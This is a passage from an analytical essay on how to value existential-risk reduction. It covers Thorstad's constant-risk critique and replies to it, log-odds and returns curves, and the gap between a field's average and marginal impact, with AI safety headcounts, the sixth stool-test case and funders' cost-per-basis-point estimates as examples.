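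Dan Keys found the constant rate confusing and proposed two stages instead. Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Suppose also that people today can affect only the first stage. To raise the overall chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸, they would have to raise the chance of surviving the first thousand from 1% to 1.01%. That is an increase of one basis point, whereas Thorstad's version required a 100,000-fold fall in the risk per century. Keys's model is also very pessimistic about the next thousand years, so its result doesn't come from assuming that things will go well.

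Thorstad replied to Keys that even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years is a fairly strong claim about the risk per century. He conceded that a constant rate is a poor stand-in for an average when the risk varies a lot between centuries, but he wanted reasons for expecting the risk to fall. On a standard view, technology causes the risk and is advancing rapidly, which suggests that the risk will rise. He added that "assignments of probability are not arguments". That is a fair reply to Keys, whose numbers were only an example, but the constant rate is also an assignment of probability, and an extraordinarily confident one if it implies that humanity's chance of lasting a billion years has 969,000 zeros after the decimal point.

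Thorstad didn't answer Benton in the thread, but another reader, Gideon Futerman, referred Benton to Thorstad's earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, which examines three reasons to expect humanity to become safer and finds them weak. The first is that humanity might grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk by the required amount. The second is that humanity might grow rich enough to spend heavily on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues with an economic model. In that model, though, consumption causes the risk, while pessimists mostly blame technology, and the model's societies divide their resources optimally, which real ones may not. The third is that humanity might settle other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 this century, against 1 in 6 overall,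 and an AI that could take control of the Earth could presumably overpower a colony on Mars.

Thorstad mentions a fourth reason in a footnote but sets it aside as too difficult for the space of a paper. Advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. For claims about AI, this is the most important of the four reasons. If AI will either destroy humanity or make it safe, the danger is by nature short-lived, and a high estimate of the risk from AI gives little information about the risk that remains afterwards.

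Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that a modest chance of reaching safety is enough to justify reducing risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that, after escaping one catastrophe, it would get there before another. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. In Bostrom's example, this reduces the value from 100 million lives to a million, which is still 20,000 times the 50 lives in the constant-risk model. Bentham's Bulldog uses much larger futures, of 10⁵² people, for which a factor of 100 hardly matters.

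The averaging itself is right, but it requires supporters of the work to believe more. A commenter, mhendric, points out that the original case needed only a dangerous technology and a large future population. The new one also needs a technology that, used well, removes nearly all the other risks, which people who don't believe in superintelligence won't accept.

It also matters whether the chance of reaching safety, p, depends on the estimate of today's risk, r. When most of the value lies in a safe future, a relative reduction is worth about r × f × p × F. Doubling r doubles that value if p stays the same. But if the evidence that doubled r also halves p, because it shows that humanity handles powerful technology badly, the value doesn't change. I think Thorstad's best point is that pessimists' reasons for a high r often count against a high p. An argument that competing companies and governments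 will always cut corners probably should lower p, but an argument that the first superhuman AI will be hard to control needn't, since it is about one event.

### Does the same effort remove the same share of any risk?

All of these results take the size of the reduction as given, but the effort that money buys may not achieve the same reduction at every baseline. Thorstad notes that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, although both cuts halve it. Elsewhere he allows that reducing a risk may be harder when the background risk is lower. Muñoz Morán kept relative reductions in the extended model because they build in diminishing returns, as with the ten projects that each removed 10% of the remaining risk.

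The assumption that a project removes the same share of any risk becomes implausible when the risk is very high. If the risk were 99%, a project that removed 1% of it would lower it to 98.01% and so nearly double humanity's chance of survival. If the risk were 99.9%, the same project would multiply that chance by 11. It would be odd if a modest project increased the chance of survival by the largest factor when the risk was highest.

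Alternatively, one can assume that a given effort shifts the log-odds of survival by a constant amount. The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, or (1 − r)/r, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are 0 at a risk of 50%, about −2.2 at 90% and about −4.6 at 99%. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, whatever the starting odds.

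| Baseline risk | Odds of survival | Risk after a shift of 0.1 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.91% | 0.09 points | 9.4% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 9.14% | 0.86 points | 8.6% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 47.5% | 2.5 points | 5.0% |
| 90% | 1 to 9 | 89.06% | 0.94 points | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1 to 99 | 98.90% | 0.10 points | 0.1% |

For a small shift s, the absolute reduction in risk is about s × r(1 − r) and the relative reduction is about s × (1 − r). A constant shift is therefore roughly a constant relative reduction in risk when the risk is low, and roughly a constant proportional increase in the chance of survival when the risk is high.

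This gives a third answer, which depends on how long the danger lasts. If the danger is brief, the value of a constant effort is proportional to r(1 − r), so it rises with the estimate up to 50% and then falls. If the risk is the same in every century, r cancels as before and the value is about s × (1 − r) × v, which falls as the estimate rises.

The choice of rule also matters when a reader applies someone else's estimate to a different baseline. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, which is a shift of about 0.01 in log-odds. The table applies both the 1% reduction and the log-odds shift to other baselines.

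| Baseline risk | Cost per basis point if the 1% share stays constant | Cost per basis point if the log-odds shift stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 million | $110 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $40 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $110 million |
| 99% | $10 million | $1 billion |

The rules give nearly the same result for baseline risks up to 10%, so the choice between them matters little for most published estimates of AI risk. But the results differ by a factor of 100 for someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain.

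The log-odds rule makes sense if the problem has some unknown difficulty, humanity makes some amount of effort, and a little more effort is most likely to be decisive when the two are close. But other curves fit that description too. If the uncertainty about the difficulty follows a normal distribution, an effort that reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points at 50% reduces it by about 1.1 points at 90% and nearly 0.2 at 99%. The reduction at 99% is almost twice what the log-odds rule gives. Nobody has data that would distinguish these curves for AI, and there may not be a smooth curve at all. A very high risk might be high because nobody has taken the obvious precautions, in which case the first few could take little effort and be very effective. Or safety might require several things to work together, so that early efforts achieve nothing until all of them are in place.

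Log-odds are also a poor measure of what an outcome is worth, even if they describe how effort affects the risk. A gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 1% or a 9% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 5%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the equivalent of about 3%, so someone maximising expected log-odds would reject the gamble in favour of a guaranteed 4% chance, making humanity less likely to survive.

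Applying the log-odds rule to a person's overall estimate of the risk can also mislead. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks the outcome is finely balanced, so a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. The second thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a risk of 1%, or nearly hopeless, with a risk of 99%. The same shift lowers the risk by about 0.09 points in the easy case and 0.10 in the hopeless one, so the expected reduction is about 0.1 points, a twenty-fifth of the first person's figure.

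## How far can the average be from what the next dollar or researcher adds?

The log-odds rule is a guess about how one fixed effort changes different levels of risk. To estimate what the next dollar adds, a donor also needs to guess how the effect grows with the effort. Let R(S) be the total reduction in risk that a field achieves by spending S dollars. The average effect of a dollar is R(S)/S, and the marginal effect is R′(S), the slope of R at S.

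The average depends only on the point the field has reached on the curve, while the slope depends on the curve's shape near that point. Someone could therefore know a field's total effect exactly without knowing what another dollar would add. Whatever the curve's shape, the average rises while the next dollar achieves more than the average and falls when it achieves less, just as a student's average mark falls after a below-average exam result.

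### Four shapes

If returns are linear, R = cS for some constant c. Every dollar then has the same effect, so the average equals the marginal. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* assumes that returns to bed nets are linear even for very large sums.

If effect R follows a power law in spending S, then R = cS^b, where b is between 0 and 1. The slope, which is what the next dollar adds, is b × cS^(b − 1), or b times the average at every level of spending. If b is 1/2, a field must spend four times as much to double its effect, and the next dollar always adds half as much as the average dollar.

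Logarithmic returns follow R = k × ln(1 + S/s), where s is the scale of spending at which returns begin to diminish noticeably. Once spending is well above s, each doubling adds about the same amount. Writing x for S/s, the average is larger than the marginal by a factor of

(1 + x) × ln(1 + x)/x

This ratio is 1.4 when spending equals s, 2.6 at ten times s, 4.7 at a hundred times s and 6.9 at a thousand times s. It has no upper limit, but it grows slowly.

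An S-shaped curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. It would suit a field that achieves little until it has enough people, or until several pieces of work fit together. A simple version is R = M × S²/(S² + h²), where M is the most the field could achieve and h is the spending that achieves half of that. The marginal effect is 2h²/(S² + h²) times the average, so it is nearly double the average at the start, equal to it at h, and a fifth of it at 3h. Before the halfway point, a donor who relies on the average will underestimate what the next dollar adds.

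The invented field, which spends $10 billion to lower the risk from 20% to 18%, has logarithmic returns with s at $100 million. For $10 billion to produce 200 basis points, k must be 200/ln(101), or about 43.3 basis points. The slope, k/(s + S), is 43.3 basis points divided by $10.1 billion, so the next basis point costs about $233 million, or 4.7 times the average of $50 million. The next $1 billion reduces risk at a slightly higher cost, about $244 million per basis point, because returns keep diminishing as the field spends it. The first $1 billion bought 104 basis points, more than the 96 bought by the other $9 billion.

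All the curves in the next table give the field the same 200 basis points for the same $10 billion.

| Returns | Average cost per basis point | Cost of the next basis point |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, halfway at $20 billion | $50 million | $31 million |
| Linear | $50 million | $50 million |
| Power law with b = 1/2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Logarithmic, s = $100 million | $50 million | $233 million |
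| S-shaped, halfway at $3 billion | $50 million | $303 million |

The next basis point costs ten times as much in the last row as in the first, and a donor could not determine from the field's accounts which row applies.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, but there is an argument for taking logarithmic returns as the default. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made it for problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a conjecture or designing an economical fusion reactor. He supposes that each problem has a difficulty, D, such that spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the problem. If people knew D, the returns curve would be a single step, but for many such problems they don't even know D's order of magnitude. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulties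 has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

Someone that ignorant should spread their belief fairly smoothly over the orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt simplifies by making it perfectly even between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

and the chance that one more dollar solves it is 1/(z × ln(y/x)).

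A problem might cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion to solve. That range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the actual cost, D. Spending $1 billion therefore gives a 50% chance of success, an average of 0.05 percentage points per million dollars. The next million adds only about 0.011 points. The ratio between these figures is 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, where 100 is the spending, z, divided by the lower limit, x. The upper limit, y, changes both figures in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ratio.

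Cotton-Barratt models a whole field as many separate problems, with difficulties that span several orders of magnitude and benefits unrelated to difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, returns are roughly logarithmic, because the problems in each tenfold band of difficulty offer the same total benefit as those in the band before but take about ten times as much effort to solve. He gets a similar result if researchers always choose the problem with the most benefit per unit of effort. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once, returns diminish more slowly. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would have halved it.

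Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources spent developing them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce, though he allows that other causes may be at work. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in young ones it followed a square root, which is the power law with b = 1/2. AI safety is a young field by most standards. If it follows the square root, the next researcher adds half the average, a much smaller drop than the logarithmic curve usually implies. Cotton-Barratt says it is uncertain how well a count of leading contributors measures progress.

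The argument assumes that we don't know how hard the problem is, so even partial knowledge can undermine it. If the solution requires a large, predictable amount of work, such as testing every new model for years, then D can't be lower than the cost of that work, and spending less than that can't solve the problem. If a slow but certain method exists, the probability is concentrated around its cost. One discovery may also matter far more than all the others together, in which case the field's returns come in one jump at an unpredictable time. Cotton-Barratt excludes this last case from his argument about fields and suggests treating such a field as a single problem of unknown difficulty.

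People can also learn from failure how hard a problem is. If they would recognise a solution and haven't found one after spending $1 billion, they can rule out the easier half of the range in the example. The chance that the next million dollars solves the problem then doubles, to about 0.022 percentage points. This reasoning is hard to apply to AI safety, because researchers can't fully confirm that a method controls superhuman AI until such an AI exists. They may already have solved the problem without knowing it, or they may be far from a solution.

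Extra research also mostly brings a discovery forward, since somebody would probably have made it later. In a model by Cotton-Barratt, if a field will spend $5 billion in the year it finds the answer, an extra $5 billion beforehand moves the answer forward by a year. For fusion, the gain is one more year of its benefits. For AI safety, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to enormous, depending on whether the answer would otherwise have come too late.

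Despite these gaps, the argument gives a usable rule of thumb. The marginal chance of success is roughly inversely proportional to everything spent so far, and depends only logarithmically on the guess about how much more the problem might need. If a solution could take up to 10,000 times the effort so far, instead of up to 100 times, the estimate only halves. Cotton-Barratt thinks his modelling assumptions usually introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three. That seems optimistic for AI, because the choice between a square root and a logarithm can produce most of an error that size.

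### 350 workers

Three short models in a forum post on the value of joining AI safety illustrate almost all the mistakes that can be made with average and marginal impact. The post describes the models as "extremely naive and simple". It assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20% and, in all three models, that 350 people work on AI safety.

The first model is logarithmic. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and one more person joining the current 350 would lower it by 49 microdooms. The second model assumes that the current workforce lowers the risk by 10 points, an average of 286 microdooms per person, and divides the credit unevenly, with a tenth of the people accounting for nine-tenths of the impact. The third model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points in a straight line, so each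 additional person would lower it by 10 microdooms.

The gap between 286 and 49 looks like a disagreement about how useful researchers are, but it isn't one. A formula that matches the description of the first model is

R(N) = 0.2 × ln(N)/ln(100,000)

where N is the number of workers. The 351st worker adds 49.6 microdooms. (With ln(1 + N) in place of ln(N), so that a field of nobody achieves nothing, it is 49.4.) The total for 350 workers is 10.2 percentage points, almost exactly what the second model assumes. Dividing that total by 350 gives an average of 291 microdooms each, against 286 in the second model. So the two models agree about what the field has achieved, and one reports the average while the other reports the marginal. The ratio between them is ln(350), or about 5.9.

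This is the same as Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, but in different units. The easiest plausible version of the problem takes one worker, the hardest takes 100,000, and solving it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. One reader of the post suggested that one more professional ought to matter less if the ideal workforce were 10 million instead of 100,000. That is right, though the change is modest. The marginal figure falls from 50 microdooms to 35 and the average from 291 to 208. The ratio stays at 5.9 because, as before, the upper limit doesn't affect it.

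The lower limit matters much more. On this curve, every tenfold increase in the workforce removes 4 percentage points of risk, so going from one worker to ten achieved as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000 would. Those first nine recruits account for 4 of the 10.2 points. If we leave out their 4 points as implausible, the average drops from 291 microdooms to 176, while the figure for the next worker stays at 50. If the curve instead starts to bend only at around 100 workers, because a field needs that many to get going, the average at 350 workers is 1.9 times the marginal figure, so an average of 291 would imply about 150 for the next person. In a logarithmic model, the marginal figure depends on the effect of the latest doubling, but the average also depends on the field's earliest days, which people tend to know least about.

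The third model's 10 microdooms is also an average, but over future workers instead of past ones. It comes from dividing 10 points among 9,650 recruits. For the same growth, the logarithmic model gives 5.8 points, or an average of 6 microdooms per recruit, but the first recruit contributes 50 and the last less than 2. A figure for "one additional career" is therefore incomplete without the number of other careers the estimate adds at the same time.

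The second model has another gap, between the mean and the typical worker. The median worker averts 31 microdooms, about a ninth of the mean, and even the worker at the 90th percentile, with 269, falls short of the mean. These numbers are shares of the credit for work the field has already done, not estimates of what a newcomer would add. Even a newcomer of average talent arrives after 350 others have taken the most promising problems.

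The author's main conclusion, that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, still holds on the author's own assumptions. With 8 billion people alive, averting a microdoom saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, so a reader could discount the figure of 49 heavily and still be impressed. But a career in AI safety and one in pandemic prevention may differ by less than a factor of six, so using the wrong figure could change which one a person chooses.

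The field has grown since the post. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work, compared with 400 in total in 2022. The true number is probably higher, since its author acknowledged in a reply to a reader that the count missed several organisations. A later estimate, from April 2026, mentions figures of around 2,000 heard in conversation. The next table keeps the formula and changes only the number of workers.

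| Workers | Total reduction | Average per worker | One more worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 microdooms | 50 microdooms | 5.9 |
| 600 | 11.1 points | 185 microdooms | 29 microdooms | 6.4 |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 microdooms | 16 microdooms | 7.0 |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 66 microdooms | 8.7 microdooms | 7.6 |

Quoting the original 286 as the effect of joining today's field of at least 1,100 people overstates the model's estimate by a factor of 18. Confusing the average with the marginal accounts for a factor of about 6, and using an old headcount accounts for the remaining factor of 3.

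### Averages as one person's effect

People still divide a field's effect by its headcount to find what one person's time is worth. The April 2026 estimate, posted on the forum LessWrong, uses this method to calculate how much each hour of work on AI risk achieves. In its central case, the field has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5% over five years of research, and about 500 billion years of human life are at stake. Multiplying these gives 12.5 billion years of life saved. Divided among 2,500 researchers over five years, that is a million years of life per researcher per year, or one life for every five minutes of work.

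(The calculation contains no baseline risk, so it treats the 5% as percentage points.)

In the units of the earlier post, the field lowers the risk by 2.5 points in expectation, or an average of 10 microdooms per researcher. If returns are logarithmic from the first researcher on, the next one adds 7.8 times less than the average (ln 2,500 ≈ 7.8) and takes nearly 40 minutes to save a life instead of five. With square-root returns, the next one takes about ten minutes. The author's pessimistic case, in which 10,000 researchers save about one life each per year of work, needs the same kind of correction. The correction could change a decision in that case, because the author compares it with donating £3,000 a year to charity, which saves 1.2 lives by the figure quoted.

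A reader asked whether much of the work was product safety with no bearing on extinction. The author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 of the roughly 2,000 people in the field do anything worthwhile can adjust the number. That makes the estimated effect of each of the 200 ten times as large, but a random newcomer has only a one-in-ten chance of being one of them, so the newcomer's expected effect is unchanged. The adjustment divides the same total effect among fewer people, and the estimate is still an average.

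Several years earlier, a forum post estimated the value of a career in AI safety under a range of opinions about AI and the future. The post argued that people who don't yet know how good they will be should expect to have the average impact of the field's members, not the lower impact of the median member. This correctly accounts for differences in talent, but the post then calculated the average by dividing the community's chance of averting disaster by its expected number of members.

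A commenter objected that a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of averting disaster that a field of 1,000 has. The commenter suggested spreading the credit over doublings of effort, with each doubling removing perhaps 5% to 10% of the risk, and expected the results to be "pretty similar but a bit smaller". A field of 1,000 people with a 10% chance of averting an otherwise certain disaster averages 0.01% per person. Under the commenter's rule, the next person would remove about 0.007% of the risk at 5% per doubling, or about 0.015% at 10%. The second figure is higher than the average because the rule also changes the total. Ten doublings, which take a field from one person to about 1,000, would remove 40% of the risk at 5% each. Diminishing returns lower the marginal figure only if the total stays fixed. Someone who adopts the doubling rule and thinks early work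 was very valuable may get about the same figure for the next person.

The post's author accepted the point and added a correction based on asking what would happen if the community were half its size. The question is useful in any field, since people may have better intuitions about a smaller community than about the slope of a curve. The author assumed that the effect of each additional person decays exponentially as the community grows, and the table compares that assumption with a power law.

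| Share of the effect that half the field would have achieved | Average ÷ marginal, power law | Average ÷ marginal, exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 18 |

Up to about 75%, the two shapes give similar corrections, so a rough answer is good enough. At 90%, the next person adds either a seventh or an eighteenth of the average, depending on the shape, so the answer no longer narrows the estimate much.

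Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down such a function. One outstanding researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still be unable to make AI safe alone, while a whole organisation might manage it. On that view, a hundred times more talent in the right arrangement could succeed where several doublings of the present effort would not, and returns would increase for a while. This is the S-shaped curve below its halfway point, where the average understates what the next dollar or researcher adds. To count on this benefit, a newcomer needs some reason to think that the field is still below the halfway point and that they would join the part of it that is about to succeed.

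### The sixth test

A famous example from medicine gives both the average and the marginal figure. In the 1970s, the American Cancer Society recommended testing a patient's stool six times for hidden blood, a sign of bowel cancer. Neuhauser and Lewicki (1975) asked what the sixth test added. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, reproduces their numbers for 10,000 people, of whom 72 have cancer. Each test catches 11 of every 12 cancers that the earlier tests missed, and people who test positive have a further examination instead of repeating the test.

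| Number of tests | Average cost per cancer found | Cost per cancer found by the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,175 | $1,175 |
| 2 | $1,507 | $5,492 |
| 3 | $1,811 | $49,150 |
| 4 | $2,059 | $469,545 |
| 5 | $2,267 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | $2,441 | $47,104,652 |

The sixth round of tests costs the least, at $12,494 against $77,550 for the first, but its marginal cost per cancer found is about 19,000 times the average because there are almost no cancers left to find. The first round finds 66 cancers and the sixth finds 0.0003, so doctors would have to give the sixth test to about 38 million people to find one cancer. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the study appeared.

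But the $47 million was calculated rather than observed. The calculation assumes that a single test finds 11 out of 12 cancers and that the tests are independent, so a cancer missed five times is as likely as any other to be found on the sixth. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and health economists were still arguing about the figure 15 years later. Brown and Burrows (1990) gave *The sixth stool guaiac test* the subtitle "$47 Million that never was". In the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990) argued in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test* that it was time to move on.

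Later data show how much depends on the first assumption. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Colorectal cancer screening* (1996) reports that this kind of test finds 26% to 92% of cancers in people without symptoms. Neuhauser and Lewicki's figure of 11 out of 12, about 92%, is at the top of that range. They also applied it to each test separately, whereas the range mostly describes six samples taken together, two from each of three stools.

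If six independent samples together find 92% of cancers, each finds about 34% of the cancers the earlier ones missed. The sixth then finds 3 cancers among the 10,000 people instead of 0.0003. At the study's prices, the sixth sample costs about $4,100 per cancer found, against an average of about $2,650, so the ratio falls from 19,000 to 1.6. The ratio rises again if the samples aren't independent, since every sample will miss a tumour that doesn't bleed.

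The sixth test still costs more per cancer than the average in either version, so Neuhauser and Lewicki were right to insist on the marginal figure. But the size of that figure came almost entirely from an assumed curve, extrapolated five tests beyond the first. Estimates for AI safety are based on much weaker knowledge of the curve, and a ratio of 5.9 between average and marginal is no more reliable than the logarithmic curve used to calculate it.

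### Asteroids already found

Astronomers have a better idea of where they are on the curve for asteroids, because they can count the large ones they have found and estimate how many remain. On the figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a dollar spent on the past survey did nearly 1,700 times as much good as a dollar spent on the remaining search would. This is because the survey lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion in total, roughly a hundred times as much as finding the remaining asteroids would, and the remaining search could cost 17 times as much as the survey did.

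The figure for the remaining search, 300,000 lives per $100, is an average over the whole $1.2 billion, just as the third model's 10 microdooms was an average over 9,650 recruits. If the remaining search also has easier and harder parts, its first $100 would yield more than 300,000 lives and its last $100 fewer. The paper doesn't give a figure for the first $100 alone, which a funder who wanted to pay for only part of the search would need.

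The size of the future doesn't affect the ratio between the past average and the value of the next dollar, but it determines whether confusing the two would change a decision. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, of 10²⁴ future people, the remaining asteroid search beats bed nets by so much that using the past average would not change the decision. On their most restricted estimate, of 10¹⁴, $100 of the past survey was worth 0.05 lives, twice the 0.025 that bed nets save. The same $100 spent on the remaining search is worth 0.00003 lives, about 800 times less than the nets. A donor who accepted the restricted estimate and relied on the survey's record would wrongly choose the asteroid search over bed nets.

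## After how much other spending does the next dollar come?

A donor who knows not to rely on a field's past average still has to decide which future dollar to evaluate. The next dollar, the next billion dollars and the last dollar a funder will ever spend are at different points on the curve that relates total spending to risk reduction, and how far apart they are depends on how much everyone else gives.

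Some guesses from 2021 show the difference. One person who answered Linch Zhang's forum question, *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, guessed how the risk over the next 100 years would change if the effective altruism movement had $50 billion and lost some of it. The guesses were 10% if it lost nothing, 10.13% for a loss of $2 billion, 10.35% for $5 billion, 10.8% for $10 billion, 12% for $20 billion and 17% for all of it. Subtracting each guess from the next gives the amount of risk that each slice of the money would prevent, by this person's estimate.

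| Slice of the $50 billion | Reduction in risk | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 500 basis points | $60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 120 basis points | $83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 45 basis points | $111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 22 basis points | $136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 13 basis points | $154 million |

The average over the whole $50 billion is $71 million per basis point, but the person who made the guesses used the $154 million figure for the last $2 billion. On these numbers, the movement should fund anything that costs less than $154 million per basis point and turn down anything that costs more, because the last $2 billion could reduce risk more per dollar.

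### Cotra's last dollar

Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that planned to give away billions of dollars, when she explained this reasoning in an early 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder gives is the least valuable. A dollar spent today can't be spent at the end, so the funder should pay for whatever is more valuable than what the last dollar would buy, and save the rest of its money.

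To apply the rule, a funder has to know what the last dollar would buy. For global poverty, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, gave Open Philanthropy a usable answer. So many people are about equally poor that the foundation could give away all its money this way before returns fell much. Cotra wanted a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could absorb a huge sum at a roughly constant, reasonable return.

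She looked for it in biosecurity. Biotechnology is expensive and already employs a lot of people, whereas AI safety was a tiny field whose main expense was paying people to think. The project she priced would cut the response time for new pathogens to perhaps a few weeks. A vaccine or antiviral then took several months to a year. The project would fund things like vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, tools for detecting and sequencing a virus on the spot, and stockpiles.

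Cotra assumed that humanity would eventually develop this capability anyway, so the money would only bring it forward. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the project would remove some fraction of one year's risk from pandemics. She estimated the cost at roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point.

This example uses the same structure with some invented inputs. Ord's 3% risk from pandemics this century, spread evenly, is about 3 basis points a year. If the new technology would prevent half of that risk, getting it a year early removes 1.5 basis points. At $20 billion per basis point, that corresponds to a $30 billion programme. If the baseline risk were 0.3% instead of 3%, it would correspond to a $3 billion programme.

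Cotra said the $20 billion estimate was meant to be conservative, because Open Philanthropy would probably spread its money over several areas and she thought AI safety was more cost-effective at the time. The figure is therefore closer to a ceiling on the price of the last basis point than a best guess at it. It also isn't an estimate for AI, although people have since quoted it as Open Philanthropy's price for reducing existential risk in general.

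Zhang found the number far from his own estimates and wondered what use a cautious figure was to a funder. His doubt was reasonable, because if additional spending can really reduce risk by a basis point for $1 billion, a foundation willing to pay up to $20 billion will approve grants at $15 billion and waste most of the money. But a cautious figure is useful for Cotra's question, which was different. Open Philanthropy was deciding how to split its money between causes, and she wanted to know whether it could spend a great deal more on existential risk without the returns falling to nothing.

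She had already begun a second estimate, this time for AI. It was to be a best guess that divided the money equally among about ten projects. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session soon after the interview, Cotra (2021) said she was working out how much risk reduction the "last long-termist dollar" would buy.

### Zhang's fund and a price worked out backwards

*.01% Fund* (Zhang, 2022) proposed a funding bar of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced, and Lifland's essay borrowed that bar. It was meant for a new funder of projects that could each lower existential risk by more than one basis point.

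These prices are less comparable with the others than they look, for two reasons. The fund would mostly avoid AI, since Zhang thought the field lacked the strategic clarity to support such estimates. The price also assumes that "everything goes well", so it leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose that a $100 million project would remove one basis point of risk if it worked, but has a 10% chance of working. Its expected reduction is a tenth of a basis point, so it costs $1 billion per basis point of expected reduction.

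Zhang's plan reduces this problem by paying in stages, starting with grants of $30,000 to $10 million. If a $10 million first stage shows whether the project will work, the funder pays the other $90 million only in the one case in ten where it will. The expected cost is then $19 million for a tenth of a basis point, or $190 million per basis point, which is much closer to the stated price.

Zhang reached his numbers partly by working back from a project that people had recently become willing to fund. He also adjusted for how much money he expected the movement to have, accepting a higher price if he expected more. A friend of his divided all the movement's money by all the remaining risk, then applied a discount because marginal projects are worse than average ones. Both methods depend on the movement's total funding, so the answer changes when a billionaire joins or leaves, even if no project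 gets better or worse.

In September 2022 Zhang added a note that the range was "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He now leaned towards higher costs, worried that other people would base large decisions on his numbers, and had no real plans to start the fund.

Another answer to Zhang's original question priced grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Its writer started from a remark by Benjamin Todd, who expected donations to this fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as donations to a global health fund. Global health grants saved a life for about $4,250, so $4,250 given to the Long-Term Future Fund would do as much good as saving 10 to 100 lives. One basis point of extinction risk is worth 800,000 lives in a population of 8 billion. The two ends of the range are therefore

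$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 100 = $34 million

$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ 10 = $340 million

The writer called this "a wrong method (writing the bottom line first)", because the result is just the assumed cost-effectiveness of the grants in different units. The calculation also counts only present lives. If Todd had future generations in mind when he made the comparison, as seems likely, the real price is higher. If future generations accounted for nine-tenths of the value he saw, the range would become $340 million to $3.4 billion.

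It is also unclear how much spending the price applies to. According to another participant, the Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its entire history. One basis point would have cost more than five times that at $34 million, and more than 50 times at $340 million. Todd's remark was about donations to a small fund, which might have had to make worse grants to grow that much.

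Another answer made this problem explicit. It gave a gut estimate of $1 billion per basis point, although its writer was sure that current grants cost less than that. They gave the higher figure because they saw little hope of expanding those grants drastically at the same quality, so the next few billion dollars would buy less risk reduction per dollar than the next dollar would.

### Tens of billions later

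Todd made a similar objection to Lifland's essay, which had put the cost of saving a present life through AI safety at $375. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk was very cost-effective. But he thought that at least tens of billions, and maybe hundreds, would be spent over the next few decades. A new donation comes on top of that spending, and he thought returns at that point were probably 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion.

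Applied to Lifland's figure, Todd's factor gives $3,750 to $37,500 per life, against $4,500 for bed nets. So for someone who counts only people alive today, bed nets would win over most of the range. (This overcorrects a little. The $375 describes $3 billion of spending, so some of the decline is already in it.)

Lifland found the objection plausible but not obvious. AI safety had no settled methods yet, so the first researchers may not have had any easy gains to make. He also thought it unclear whether past work, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm. If he was right, the field's average effect may have been near zero or negative, and in that case nobody could estimate the effect of the next dollar by multiplying the average.

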